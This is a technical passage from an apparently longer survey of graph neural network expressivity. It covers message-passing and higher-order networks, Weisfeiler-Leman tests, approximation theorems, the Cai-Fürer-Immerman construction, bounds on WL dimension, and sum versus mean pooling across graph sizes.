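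The proof treats a function with one value per vertex as an ordinary function on pairs of an input and one of its vertices. Azizian and Lelarge credit this idea to Maehara and Hoang. Each input has n vertices, so the set of pairs is compact if K is, and the argument with maxima and minima works on pairs as it does on graphs.

### Graphs with at most N vertices

The theorem also holds on a compact set of graphs with different numbers of vertices, as long as no graph has more than N. Azizian and Lelarge only sketch the proof. For each size n from 1 to N, they find a network $F_n$ that approximates the target on graphs with n vertices, and a function $l_n$ that is close to 1 on those graphs and close to 0 on all others. The sum of the products $l_n F_n$ then approximates the target on all sizes. The functions $l_n$ are easy to obtain, because adding a 1 for each vertex gives the size of the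 graph.

The smallest worst-case error a message-passing network can achieve when approximating the number of triangles on all 208 unlabelled graphs with at most six vertices is still 1. Graphs of different sizes are never 1-WL-equivalent, and 1-WL identifies every graph with five vertices or fewer.

Nicolas Keriven and Gabriel Peyré had already proved an approximation theorem for graphs of bounded size in *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019). Their networks store values for tuples of vertices, and they needed longer and longer tuples to approximate every function. Like Azizian and Lelarge's extension, theirs is a fixed-size result. For message-passing networks, a version that holds uniformly across all graph sizes can fail, as the parity of the number of edges shows.

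### Universality and isomorphism testing

A class of networks is universal on a domain if it can approximate every continuous invariant function there. If the domain is compact, and networks in the class can be run side by side with their outputs fed to a final perceptron, the class is universal exactly when it can separate every pair of non-isomorphic graphs in the domain.

Suppose the class is universal and G and H are not isomorphic. Let T(X) be the smallest distance between an input X and any renumbered copy of G, where inputs with different edges are at distance 1 or more. T is continuous and invariant, with T(G) = 0 and T(H) = d > 0. A network within d/3 of T returns at most d/3 on G and at least 2d/3 on H, so it separates them. Conversely, suppose the class separates all non-isomorphic graphs. Any two inputs it cannot separate are then renumbered copies of the same graph. Every invariant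 function takes the same value on both, so the closure contains all continuous invariant functions.

Zhengdao Chen and others established this equivalence for a class of networks in 2019, in *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs*. Such a class is therefore universal on graphs with n vertices exactly when it can distinguish every pair of non-isomorphic graphs of that size. Message-passing networks cannot do this for n ≥ 6. Azizian and Lelarge's theorem extends the equivalence to classes that are not universal by replacing isomorphic graphs with graphs that the class cannot separate.

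Message-passing networks can be universal on a smaller domain, such as trees. Jegelka notes that 1-WL distinguishes any two non-isomorphic trees. Message-passing networks can therefore approximate every continuous invariant function on trees with n vertices. One such function is the diameter, which they cannot determine on graphs in general. For unlabelled trees, the finite construction computes the diameter exactly.

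### Approximation in probability

An older theorem requires neither continuity nor compactness, but it allows the approximation to fail on a small share of inputs. Franco Scarselli and others proved it for the original graph neural network model in *Computational Capabilities of Graph Neural Networks* (2009), nine years before Xu and colleagues linked modern networks to 1-WL. D'Inverno, Bianchini and colleagues extended it to modern message-passing networks in *On the approximation capability of GNNs in node classification/regression tasks* (2024).

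The domain contains connected graphs with at most r vertices and real features, along with a probability distribution on pairs of a graph and a vertex. The target τ assigns a number to each pair. It has to be measurable, a very weak condition that allows jumps, and it must take the same value at any two vertices with the same unfolding tree. Then for every ε > 0 and every λ between 0 and 1 there is a network with output φ such that

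$$P\big(|\tau(G,v) - \varphi(G,v)| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \lambda.$$

The network has 2r − 1 layers, and each vertex carries a single real number between layers.

The proof reduces the problem to finitely many graphs. It sets aside a set of probability at most λ and cuts the rest of the domain into finitely many pieces, so that all graphs in a piece have the same edges and only slightly different features. It then represents each piece by a single graph with whole-number features. On these representatives, the layers encode the unfolding tree of each vertex as a number, and the readout maps that number to the target value.

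The target that equals 1 when x + y > 1 and 0 otherwise had a worst-case error of at least 1/2. A ramp that rises from 0 at x + y = 1 to 1 at x + y = 1.01 differs from this target only when x + y lies strictly between these values. If x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability just under 1%. For sin x on a single vertex, if x follows a standard normal distribution, it lies between −4 and 4 with probability above 99.99%, so a network that is accurate on this interval is accurate with at least that probability.

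A result in probability does not bound the error on the excluded inputs, and a change in the distribution can make those inputs common. It also does not help with 1-WL-equivalent graphs, because the target must already take the same value whenever the unfolding trees are the same.

The number of layers depends on the maximum number of vertices, r. D'Inverno and colleagues adapt an argument of Krebs and Verbitsky to show that two vertices in connected graphs with at most r vertices have the same unfolding tree exactly when their trees agree to depth 2r − 1. They explain that it can take about r rounds for some vertex to get a colour that does not occur in the other graph, and about r more for the difference to spread to all vertices. This gives 19 layers for r = 10 and 19,999 for r = 10,000. In the latter case the bound cannot be much smaller, because Krebs and Verbitsky construct graphs whose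 unfolding trees agree to depth 18,400 before differing. The appendix states the finite case with only r + 1 steps, which is too few for large r by the same lower bound, so 2r − 1 is the number to rely on.

A single number per vertex is enough because cutting the domain into pieces leaves only finitely many feature values, and one number can encode any multiset of those. The earlier result that a continuous sum encoding of M real numbers needs M coordinates does not apply, because it concerns all real features at once. The functions inside the layers have no size limit, and D'Inverno and colleagues expect them to become more complicated as the vectors get shorter.

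Azizian and Lelarge's results cover predictions for single vertices as well as whole graphs, although D'Inverno and colleagues describe results based on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem as limited to whole graphs. Azizian and Lelarge allow targets that depend on the colour counts of the whole graph, while D'Inverno and colleagues' networks have no sum over all vertices. For example, Azizian and Lelarge's results cover the number of vertices as a target on graphs with up to N vertices, but D'Inverno and colleagues exclude it on a domain that contains both the triangle and the six-cycle.

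Their experiments test the finite case. They took molecules from QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, removed all atom types and ran 1-WL for four rounds. They kept only the 1-WL classes with more molecules than a threshold set between 30 and 45, and gave each class its own target value, with the values evenly spaced between 0 and 1. A four-layer Graph Isomorphism Network had to output each molecule's target to within half the spacing. In every setting, even with vectors of length 4, its average accuracy over 15 runs was at least 96% and at least one run reached 100%. They measured accuracy only on the training data, so the experiments show that training can find weights close to those in the finite construction, but not how well such a network does on new molecules.

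## Higher-order tests and the networks that match them

Weisfeiler and Leman's 1968 paper extended the colouring from single vertices to pairs, which is enough to distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles. Later tests colour k-tuples of vertices for any k, and each test has a matching class of neural networks that store a vector for every k-tuple. For graphs of a fixed size, these networks can approximate a continuous graph invariant if and only if the test determines it.

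### Two ways to recolour a tuple

A k-tuple is an ordered list of k vertices, possibly with repeats. A graph with n vertices has $n^k$ of them, so the six-cycle has 36 pairs. The literature uses the name k-WL for two different tests that colour k-tuples, oblivious k-WL and folklore k-WL.

Both tests start by colouring each tuple with its isomorphism type, which records which positions hold the same vertex, which hold adjacent vertices, and any labels. In an unlabelled graph, a pair is either a loop (u, u), an edge, or a non-edge (two different vertices that are not adjacent).

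In each round, oblivious k-WL recolours a tuple one position at a time:

1. Put every vertex w of the graph into position 1 in turn, leave the other positions alone, and collect the n resulting colours in a multiset.
2. Do the same for each of the other positions, which gives k separate multisets.
3. Give the tuple a new colour that stands for its old colour and these k multisets.

Folklore k-WL goes one vertex at a time:

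1. Take a vertex w, put it into position 1, then into position 2 instead, and so on, and write the k resulting colours as a list.
2. Do the same for every other vertex, which gives n lists.
3. Give the tuple a new colour that stands for its old colour and the multiset of these n lists.

For pairs, the two rules are

$$\text{oblivious:}\quad c^{(t+1)}_{uv} = \text{Relabel}\big(c^{(t)}_{uv},\ \{\!\{c^{(t)}_{wv} : w\}\!\},\ \{\!\{c^{(t)}_{uw} : w\}\!\}\big),$$

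$$\text{folklore:}\quad c^{(t+1)}_{uv} = \text{Relabel}\big(c^{(t)}_{uv},\ \{\!\{(c^{(t)}_{wv},\, c^{(t)}_{uw}) : w\}\!\}\big).$$

The folklore rule keeps the two colours that belong to the same w together, and the oblivious rule mixes them up. To see the effect, number the six-cycle from 1 to 6 around the ring and the triangles 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. The pair (1, 2) is an edge in both graphs. Its first round reads these colours:

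| w | Six-cycle: (w, 2) and (1, w) | Two triangles: (w, 2) and (1, w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | edge, loop | edge, loop |
| 2 | loop, edge | loop, edge |
| 3 | edge, non-edge | edge, edge |
| 4 | non-edge, non-edge | non-edge, non-edge |
| 5 | non-edge, non-edge | non-edge, non-edge |
| 6 | non-edge, edge | non-edge, non-edge |

The combination "edge, edge" occurs only in the right-hand column. It means that w is a neighbour of both 1 and 2, so the three vertices form a triangle. Folklore 2-WL therefore gives the twelve edge pairs of the two triangles a colour that no pair in the six-cycle has, which separates the graphs in one round. The oblivious test counts the (w, 2) colours and the (1, w) colours in the table separately, and in both graphs each count gives two edges, one loop and three non-edges. The same happens for every other pair, because every vertex has two neighbours, so oblivious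 2-WL never separates the graphs.

Folklore 2-WL also determines distances. Two vertices are within $2^{t+1}$ steps of each other exactly when some vertex w is within $2^t$ steps of both, so t rounds are enough to find every distance up to $2^t$. On a path with 101 vertices, seven rounds are enough to find the distance between the two ends, while messages that travel one edge per layer need 100 layers to get from one end to the other. The test can therefore determine a graph's diameter, which message-passing networks cannot.

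The oblivious test can make up for mixing the colours by using tuples that are one vertex longer. Oblivious 3-WL starts by colouring triples with their isomorphism types, so it finds twelve triples with three edges in the two triangles and none in the six-cycle before the first round. In general, folklore k-WL separates exactly the same pairs of graphs as oblivious (k+1)-WL, but it stores fewer colours:

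| Oblivious name | Folklore name | Colours stored, oblivious | Colours stored, folklore |
|---|---|---|---|
| oblivious 2-WL | 1-WL | $n^2$ | $n$ |
| oblivious 3-WL | folklore 2-WL | $n^3$ | $n^2$ |
| oblivious 4-WL | folklore 3-WL | $n^4$ | $n^3$ |

Machine-learning and graph-theory papers often use the same name for different rows of this table. Azizian and Lelarge use "3-WL" for the oblivious test on triples. *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in $O(n)$ Rounds* (Döring and Neuen, 2026) uses it for the folklore test, which is one level stronger.

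### Networks that store a vector for each tuple

A linear network of order k keeps a vector for every k-tuple. Each layer applies a linear map L to the whole table of vectors and then a learned function to each entry separately. L must be equivariant, so for k = 2 the weight with which the input entry (p, q) enters the output entry (i, j) can depend only on which of the four indices are equal. Four indices have 15 possible patterns of equality, so L is a combination of 15 fixed maps, whatever the size of the graph. Summing each row is one such combination, and swapping (i, j) with (j, i) is another. For k = 3 there are 203 fixed maps.

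A folklore network of order k has layers modelled on the folklore test. For pairs, the layer in Azizian and Lelarge's paper is

$$x^{(t+1)}_{uv} = f_0\Big(x^{(t)}_{uv},\ \sum_{w} f_1\big(x^{(t)}_{wv}\big)\, f_2\big(x^{(t)}_{uw}\big)\Big),$$

where $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are learned and the product works component by component. The sum over w is a matrix multiplication. For longer tuples, each term of the sum is a product of k factors, one for each position that w can take.

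One such layer counts triangles. Let $x_{uv}$ be 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ leave it unchanged. The sum is then the number y of common neighbours of u and v. Set

$$f_0(x, y) = \text{ReLU}\big(y - n(1 - x)\big),$$

which is y if u and v are adjacent and 0 if they are not, because y is at most n. Summing over all pairs counts every triangle six times, so the readout divides by 6. The result is 0 for the six-cycle and 2 for the two triangles. On the 156 unlabelled graphs with six vertices, where no message-passing network can have a worst-case error below 1, this network makes no error at all.

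The induction that bounds message-passing networks also works for tuples. If two tuples have the same colour after t rounds, a network of the matching kind gives them the same vector after t layers. The converse requires layers that give different colours different vectors, as in the constructions for message passing. Haggai Maron, Floris Geerts and others showed that linear networks of order k separate exactly the pairs of graphs that oblivious k-WL separates. Maron and others also proved that folklore networks of order k separate every pair that folklore k-WL separates, and Azizian and Lelarge proved that they separate no others.

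The approximation theorem takes the same form as before. The inputs now come from a compact set K of n × n tables with real features for every pair of vertices, so the theorem covers real-valued edge weights, which the one for message-passing networks leaves out. The closures are

$$\overline{\text{linear, order } k} = \{f : f(G) = f(H) \text{ if } G, H \text{ are oblivious } k\text{-WL-equivalent}\},$$

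$$\overline{\text{folklore, order } k} = \{f : f(G) = f(H) \text{ if } G, H \text{ are folklore } k\text{-WL-equivalent}\},$$

where f runs over the continuous invariant functions on K. The Stone–Weierstrass argument needs to know only which graphs the networks can separate, so it carries over unchanged. So does the formula for the smallest possible worst-case error, with the classes of the stronger test in place of those of 1-WL.

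To make a prediction at a vertex, the network adds up the vectors of all tuples that begin with that vertex, and the test colours the vertex with the multiset of those tuples' colours. The continuous vertex invariants that folklore networks of order k can approximate are then exactly those that these colours determine. For linear networks, Azizian and Lelarge prove only that every continuous vertex invariant determined by the oblivious colours can be approximated, so these networks might approximate others too.

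If only the vertices carry features, linear networks of order 2 approximate the same graph invariants as message-passing networks, although they store $n^2$ vectors instead of $n$. Folklore networks of order 2 also store $n^2$ vectors but approximate strictly more invariants. Networks of order $n$ are universal on graphs with $n$ vertices, because the isomorphism type of a tuple that lists every vertex once describes the whole graph.

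Some variants are designed to reach part of this power with less computation. In 2018, Morris, Ritzert and colleagues used sets of k vertices instead of tuples. A graph with 100 vertices has 161,700 sets of three but a million triples. In 2020, Christopher Morris, Gaurav Rattan and Petra Mutzel proposed a local version that replaces a vertex in a tuple only with one of its neighbours. In a graph with 1,000 vertices of degree 4, updating a pair's colour then uses 8 other colours per round instead of 2,000. Azizian and Lelarge's general theorem also covers such networks.

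### What each level can count

1-WL-equivalent graphs have equal numbers of homomorphisms from every tree. The theorem of Dvořák and of Dell, Grohe and Rattan extends this to all levels of the test, with graphs of bounded treewidth in place of trees. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest k for which groups of at most k + 1 vertices can cover the graph and be arranged in a tree that meets two conditions. The two ends of every edge must share a group, and the groups that contain any given vertex must be connected in the tree. Trees with at least one edge have treewidth 1, cycles have treewidth 2, and a 4-clique has treewidth 3, since all its vertices must share one group.

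Two graphs are folklore k-WL-equivalent exactly when every graph of treewidth at most k has the same number of homomorphisms to both. The treewidth bound is k because one can count homomorphisms a group of vertices at a time, tracking the images of k vertices while summing over the possible images of one more.

For k = 2 this includes cycles. A homomorphism from a cycle of length ℓ is a closed walk with ℓ steps, and their number is $\lambda_1^\ell + \dots + \lambda_n^\ell$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. The sums for all ℓ determine the eigenvalues, so folklore 2-WL determines the spectrum. For ℓ = 3, the sum is 0 for the six-cycle and 8 + 8 − 4 = 12 for the two triangles.

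Folklore 2-WL also determines the number of actual cycles of each length up to seven. As with the four-vertex path, the count depends on the graphs formed by merging vertices. Merging vertices of a cycle this short never produces a graph of treewidth 3, because the smallest such graph is the 4-clique and a closed walk through all its edges needs at least eight steps. Each vertex of the 4-clique has three edges, and a closed walk uses an even number of steps at each vertex, so it needs at least four there. Folklore 2-WL therefore distinguishes decalin from bicyclopentyl, which no message-passing network can do, because bicyclopentyl has two cycles of length five and decalin has none.

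Döring and Neuen recall that folklore 2-WL separates almost every regular graph from all others, while 1-WL cannot separate regular graphs of the same size and degree. Kiefer, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer proved that folklore 3-WL separates all non-isomorphic planar graphs, which are those that can be drawn without crossing edges. An older bound for planar graphs, due to Cai, Fürer and Immerman, allowed k to grow like √n, and Azizian and Lelarge still base their conclusion on it. With the newer result, folklore networks of order 3, or linear networks of order 4, are universal on unlabelled planar graphs with n vertices for every n, although the network itself still depends on n.

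Martin Grohe proved that for every class of graphs that excludes a minor, such as the planar graphs, some fixed k is enough for the k-dimensional test to distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs in the class. A class excludes a minor if some fixed graph cannot be obtained from any member of the class by deleting vertices and edges and contracting edges.

### Why no fixed k is enough for all graphs

Cai, Fürer and Immerman showed in 1992 that for every k, the k-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test fails to distinguish some pair of non-isomorphic graphs. The two graphs in their construction differ by a single change that a test can detect only by examining many parts of the graph at once.

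A small case uses the 4-clique as a base graph. The construction replaces each base vertex with a group of four new vertices, one for each subset of its three edges that has an even number of members (the empty set and the three pairs). For each base edge uv, it joins the vertex for a subset S at u to the vertex for a subset T at v if both subsets contain uv or neither does. The result has 16 vertices, each with six neighbours, two in each of the other groups.

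The second graph follows the same rules except on one base edge, where the vertices are adjacent if S and T disagree. This reversal is the twist, and its position does not matter because renaming the vertices in one group can move it. If e and f are two edges at v, the renaming adds e to every subset at v that lacks it, removes e from every subset that has it, and does the same for f. The subset sizes stay even, and a twist on e becomes a twist on f.

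The two graphs are not isomorphic, because only the first contains a 4-clique. Such a clique must have one vertex in each group. In the first graph, the four empty sets form a 4-clique, and there are eight 4-cliques in total. In the second, a 4-clique would consist of four even subsets that agree on five base edges and disagree on the twisted one. The sizes of these subsets would add up to an even number. But each of the five edges would contribute 0 or 2 to the total and the twisted edge would contribute 1, making the total odd, so no 4-clique exists.

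Folklore 2-WL cannot see the difference. In both graphs any two vertices have exactly two common neighbours:

- For vertices in different groups, each of the two remaining groups contributes one, because an even subset of three edges is fixed once we know whether it contains two of them.
- Two vertices in the same group agree on exactly one base edge, and the two common neighbours lie at its other end.

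Every edge pair therefore has the same signature in both graphs, as does every non-edge pair, so the colours never split beyond loops, edges and non-edges. Every folklore network of order 2 returns the same number for both graphs, so any count of 4-cliques it gives is off by at least 4 on one of them. Folklore 3-WL separates the graphs in one round because it checks whether a triangle has a fourth vertex adjacent to all three corners.

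The first of these two graphs is the 4 × 4 rook's graph, whose vertices are the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, with an edge between two squares if a rook can move from one to the other. The second is the Shrikhande graph. The six neighbours of any vertex form two triangles in the rook's graph and a six-cycle in the Shrikhande graph, so the pair that 1-WL cannot distinguish appears inside the pair that folklore 2-WL cannot distinguish.

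For larger k, the construction uses a larger base graph in which every vertex has three edges, and labels each new vertex with the name of its group. The parity argument still shows that the twisted and untwisted graphs are not isomorphic. A k-tuple touches at most k groups. If removing those groups leaves a large connected part of the base graph, the twist can be anywhere in that part, and the colours of the tuple do not depend on where. The test detects the twist only if it can confine it by tracking k + 1 groups and replacing them one at a time, which is possible exactly when the base graph has treewidth at most k. The 4-clique has treewidth 3, and there are base graphs of any treewidth, so no fixed k works for all graphs.

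### How large k has to be

The Weisfeiler-Leman dimension of a graph is the smallest k for which folklore k-WL separates it from every non-isomorphic graph. Trees have dimension 1, the six-cycle has dimension 2, the rook's graph has dimension 3, and planar graphs have dimension at most 3.

*An Upper Bound on the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension* (Schneider and Schweitzer, 2025) proves the best upper bound for general graphs with n vertices, which is 0.15n + o(n), where o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n. Earlier bounds were n/2 + 1.5, n/3 + 2 and n/4 + o(n). The proof gives selected vertices colours of their own. Each such step lowers the dimension by at most 1, so if s steps leave a graph of dimension r, the original graph has dimension at most r + s. Each new colour also splits other colour classes, and the difficulty is choosing vertices whose colours split a lot. Once all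 classes have at most seven vertices, a separate analysis bounds the dimension by 0.05n + o(n).

The lower bound applies the construction with twists to random graphs in which every vertex has three neighbours. Such graphs with m vertices almost always have treewidth at least 0.04201m. The construction replaces each vertex with four, so n = 4m, and Schneider and Schweitzer get a lower bound of about 0.0105n on the dimension. For graphs with 10,000 vertices, the largest dimension is therefore between 105 and 1,500, ignoring lower-order terms.

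A graph's Weisfeiler-Leman dimension is the order of the test it requires. *Computational Complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension* (Lichter, Raßmann and Schweitzer, 2025) shows that deciding whether this dimension is at most k is NP-hard when k is part of the input, even if at most four vertices share any label, as in the labelled graphs with twists. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where k is fixed and at most five vertices share a label.

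### Memory, time and the number of layers

Storage grows by a factor of n with each order. The table gives the cost of one layer on a graph with 1,000 vertices of degree 4, if every vector has 64 numbers of four bytes each:

| Network | Vectors | Memory | Terms to sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 1,000 | 256 kB | 4,000 |
| Folklore, order 2 | 1 million | 256 MB | 1 billion |
| Folklore, order 3 | 1 billion | 256 GB | 1 trillion |

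A linear network needs order 3 to match the folklore network of order 2, which raises the memory required from 256 MB to 256 GB. Azizian and Lelarge consider both kinds of network of little practical use at order 3 and above. Message passing works on each neighbourhood separately, so it needs less computation on sparse graphs, while the folklore layer of order 2 multiplies full n × n matrices even if the graph has few edges.

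The test's running time grows with k in the same way. According to Schneider and Schweitzer, folklore k-WL takes O($n^{k+1}$ log n) time, which is polynomial for every fixed k.

The number of rounds matters too, because a network needs about as many layers to reproduce the final colouring. Folklore k-WL colours $n^k$ tuples, so it could in principle take up to $n^k - 1$ rounds. Döring and Neuen prove that folklore 2-WL stops within 5(n − 1) rounds, which for 100 vertices is 495 instead of 9,999. Martin Fürer's lower bound is also linear in n, so only the constant factor is still open. In their proof, Döring and Neuen represent each colour class of pairs as a matrix of zeros and ones. The (u, v) entry in the product of two such matrices is the number of vertices w for which (u, w) has one given colour and (w, v) another, so the matrices of each round generate all products of two matrices from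 the round before. Döring and Neuen show that a sequence of sets that grows in this way can have at most 5(n − 1) steps.

For k = 3, the upper bound is 3n + 5n(n − 1) rounds, or 49,800 for a graph with 100 vertices. For general k, it grows like $n^{k-1}$, while the best lower bound grows like $n^{k/2}$. Many graphs need far fewer rounds. For planar graphs, there is a fixed k for which the test decides isomorphism in O(log n) rounds.

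### Universality and the graph isomorphism problem

If a network gives different outputs to any two non-isomorphic graphs with n vertices, one can test whether two such graphs are isomorphic by running it on both and comparing the outputs. If such networks existed for every n, with size and numerical precision polynomial in n, and if one could compute their weights in polynomial time, graph isomorphism would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

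No polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism is known, and computer scientists do not expect the problem to be NP-hard either (*Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs*, 2026). The fastest general method, from *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, November 2026), takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$. The previous explicit bound was $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$, from Harald Helfgott's analysis of an algorithm by László Babai. For 1,024 vertices, ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, the bound falls from $2^{1000}$ to $2^{100}$.

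An architecture that is universal for every n, efficient to run and easy to set up would therefore settle a famous open problem. Higher-order networks do not settle it because their order has to grow with n. With order 0.15n, a network for graphs with 100 vertices would store about $10^{30}$ vectors.

Low-dimensional WL can fail on graphs that other methods handle easily. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz point out that a linear-time algorithm canonically labels Cai, Fürer and Immerman's graphs, so that isomorphic graphs come out identical. These include graphs with labels and maximum degree 3 that require a WL dimension proportional to n. For graphs of maximum degree d, Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz's algorithm takes time $n^{O(\log d)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed d. Algorithms with such bounds combine colour refinement with permutation group theory. Babai's, for instance, uses folklore k-WL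 with k of order log n in one of its steps.

### An early test on matching graphs

Azizian and Lelarge tested a folklore network of order 2 on a problem that requires a prediction for each vertex. Given a graph and a noisy copy of it with the vertices in unknown order, the network has to match each vertex to its counterpart in the copy. In general, finding the matching that makes the most edges coincide is NP-hard.

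The first graph in each pair was random, with 50 vertices and an edge between any two of them with probability 0.2. The noise level p is the probability that an edge of the first graph is missing from the second. Each non-edge became an edge with probability p/4, which kept the expected number of edges the same. At p = 0.1, about 24 of some 245 edges were removed and about as many were added. A second experiment used random regular graphs of degree 10.

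The same two-layer network computed a vector for each vertex in both graphs. The inner products of these vectors gave a 50 × 50 table of similarities, and an assignment algorithm turned the table into a one-to-one matching. Azizian and Lelarge trained on 20,000 pairs of graphs and tested on 1,000 more.

The folklore network matched a much larger fraction of vertices correctly than a spectral method, a method based on semidefinite programming and an earlier message-passing network. The other methods failed on regular graphs. 1-WL explains the failure of message passing. The first graph is regular at every noise level, so without vertex features, message passing gives all 50 of its vertices the same vector. Every matching then looks equally good, and a random guess gets one vertex in 50 right on average.

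Azizian and Lelarge also trained separate networks on regular graphs at noise levels from 0 to 0.22 and tested each network at all levels. Most worked at levels they were not trained on, and the one trained at about 0.1 did best overall. In another experiment, the number of vertices varied around an average of 45. The training and test graphs always came from the same random model, so these results do not show how the network would do on matching problems from other sources.

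## One network for graphs of every size

Azizian and Lelarge's theorem lets the network depend on the number of vertices. In practice, a network has a fixed number of layers and fixed weights, and people run it on graphs larger than those it was trained on. Such a network can still approximate only functions that 1-WL determines, because the induction behind that limit works at every size. But it cannot approximate many of these functions, because a fixed number of layers covers only a fixed distance and pooling loses information once neighbourhoods can grow without bound.

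### A fixed number of layers

Suppose some vertices of a graph with n vertices are red, and the target at each vertex is 1 if its component contains a red vertex and 0 otherwise. 1-WL determines this target, because a vertex's unfolding tree to depth n contains a red vertex exactly when its component does.

At a fixed size the target is easy to compute. Give red vertices the value 1 and all others 0, and let every layer compute

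$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \text{clip}\Big(h_v^{(t)} + \sum_{u \text{ a neighbour of } v} h_u^{(t)}\Big), \qquad \text{clip}(z) = \text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z-1).$$

The clip function leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. After d layers the value is 1 at every vertex within d steps of a red vertex and 0 elsewhere. Two vertices in the same component of an n-vertex graph are at most n − 1 steps apart, so n − 1 layers give the exact answer.

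If the number of layers is fixed at d, a network without a readout fails on a path with d + 2 vertices. Suppose only the last vertex is red in one copy of the path, and no vertex is red in the other. The first vertex is d + 1 steps from the last, so the network gives it the same output in both copies, while the targets are 1 and 0. The error is therefore at least 1/2 on one of them. For example, a network with ten layers fails on a path with 12 vertices. On a path with 1,000 vertices, only 11 lie within ten steps of the red end, and at each of the other 989 the errors on the two copies add up to at least 1.

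The lower bound on the error can also grow without limit. Suppose the target is the number of steps to the nearest red vertex. A ten-layer network gives the first vertex of a path the same output whether the red vertex is 11 or 1,011 steps away, so its error is at least 500 in at least one of the two cases.

With a global readout in its layers, a network can determine at every vertex whether the graph contains a red vertex, which settles the first question on connected graphs but not on graphs in general. For a network with d layers, suppose graphs A and B each consist of two paths with 2d + 2 vertices, or 22 vertices per path for ten layers. In A, each path has one red end. In B, one path has two red ends and the other has none. Every vertex is within d steps of exactly one end of its path, so its colour after d rounds depends only on its distance from that end and on whether the end is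 red. Both graphs have two red ends and two plain ones, so their colour counts agree for d rounds and every readout returns the same result in both. A plain end therefore gets the same output in A and B, but its target is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the error is again at least 1/2 on one of the graphs.

More layers would solve each of these examples, but they would not help with the parity of the number of edges. No single network computes this parity on all graphs made of separate edges, although 1-WL determines it after one round. That failure comes from pooling and the ReLU functions around it.

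### Sum against mean and maximum

At a fixed size, networks that pool by sum separate everything 1-WL separates, and networks that pool by mean or maximum separate less. But when one network has to serve graphs of every size, sum networks cannot do everything the others can, as Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe prove in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* (2023). Their result concerns size-uniform approximation at every vertex, by networks whose layers consist of ReLU networks.

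Their example is a star whose centre has the feature 0 and whose k leaves all have the feature c, a positive whole number. The target at the centre is c. One layer with mean or maximum pooling returns c exactly for all k and c. A sum network can return c for one value of k by dividing the sum kc by k, but a weight of 1/10, which is right for ten leaves, gives 2c for twenty.

Using more layers does not help. The argument goes through polynomials:

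1. All leaves have equal vectors, so each layer computes only two different vectors, one for the centre and one for the leaves. Every ReLU unit either returns 0 or passes its input on, which leaves finitely many on-off patterns for the whole network. For each pattern, the output at the centre is a polynomial in k and c.
2. The centre receives the number c only through the leaves, whose vectors the sum multiplies by k. Layers never multiply features by one another, so c appears only to the first power. The polynomials therefore have the form A(k) + k·B(k)·c.
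3. Fix k and let c grow. From some point on the pattern no longer changes, and the output is a straight line in c with slope k·B(k). The error stays bounded only if this slope is exactly 1.
4. There are finitely many polynomials B and infinitely many values of k, so some B would have to satisfy k·B(k) = 1 for infinitely many k. A polynomial equation with infinitely many solutions holds for every k, but at k = 0 the left side is 0.

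For every sum network there is thus a number of leaves k at which the error grows without limit as c grows.

Yet a single sum network distinguishes all these stars. If every leaf sends its feature c and a 1, the centre of a star with k leaves receives kc and k, which together identify the star. To recover c, the network would have to divide kc by k, which no ReLU network can do on an unbounded range. Separation was enough for approximation at a fixed size because the domain was compact, as the Stone–Weierstrass theorem requires, but the set of all stars with all features is not compact.

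With features between 0 and 1, one sum network can imitate a mean or maximum layer to within ε at every size. Rosenbluth and colleagues give a construction in which the number of units grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, and they do not know whether a substantially smaller one exists. For the mean, let the neighbours send x and 1, so that the vertex receives their total S and their number k. The mean is above a threshold t exactly when S − tk is positive. Now compute

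$$\varepsilon \sum_{j} \text{clip}\Big(\frac{S - j\varepsilon k}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

for the thresholds jε = 0, ε, 2ε and so on below 1. Each threshold that lies at least ε below the mean contributes ε, each one above the mean contributes nothing, and at most one lies in between. For neighbours with 0.25, 0.6 and 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the result is 0.6, and the true mean is 0.55. The degree plays no part in the error. Imitating a whole mean network costs more, because the size of the sum network in their construction grows exponentially with the number of layers.

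Even with bounded features, sum pooling is not sufficient for every target. Suppose a centre is joined to k middle vertices, each middle vertex is joined to the same c outer vertices, and every vertex has the feature 1. The target at the centre is c. A sum layer gives each middle vertex its degree, c + 1, and a mean or maximum layer then passes that number to the centre. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that sum layers alone cannot approximate this target. Mean or maximum layers alone cannot either, because they give every vertex the same vector.

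Even a network that uses all three kinds of pooling cannot approximate √k or the parity of k at the centre of a star with k leaves and no features, although 1-WL determines the degree of the centre after one round. The network's output at the centre is a piecewise polynomial function of k, and the architecture limits the number of pieces.

### How many colours a fixed network can keep apart

One can also count how many different outputs a network has on graphs with n vertices, instead of looking for single functions it cannot express. Rosenbluth (2026) proves in *Lost in Aggregation* that, on graphs without features, this number grows only polynomially with n for a ReLU network with rational weights and sum, mean or maximum pooling.

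The proof bounds the number of bits in the values the network computes. The sum of n numbers with b bits each has at most about b + log₂ n bits, and a ReLU network with fixed rational weights lengthens its input by at most a constant factor. All vertices start with the value 1, so after any fixed number of layers, the length of every pooled result is at most proportional to log n. The final value at a vertex depends only on the pooled results it received. Together these have at most C·log₂ n bits for some constant C, so the final value can take at most about $n^C$ values.

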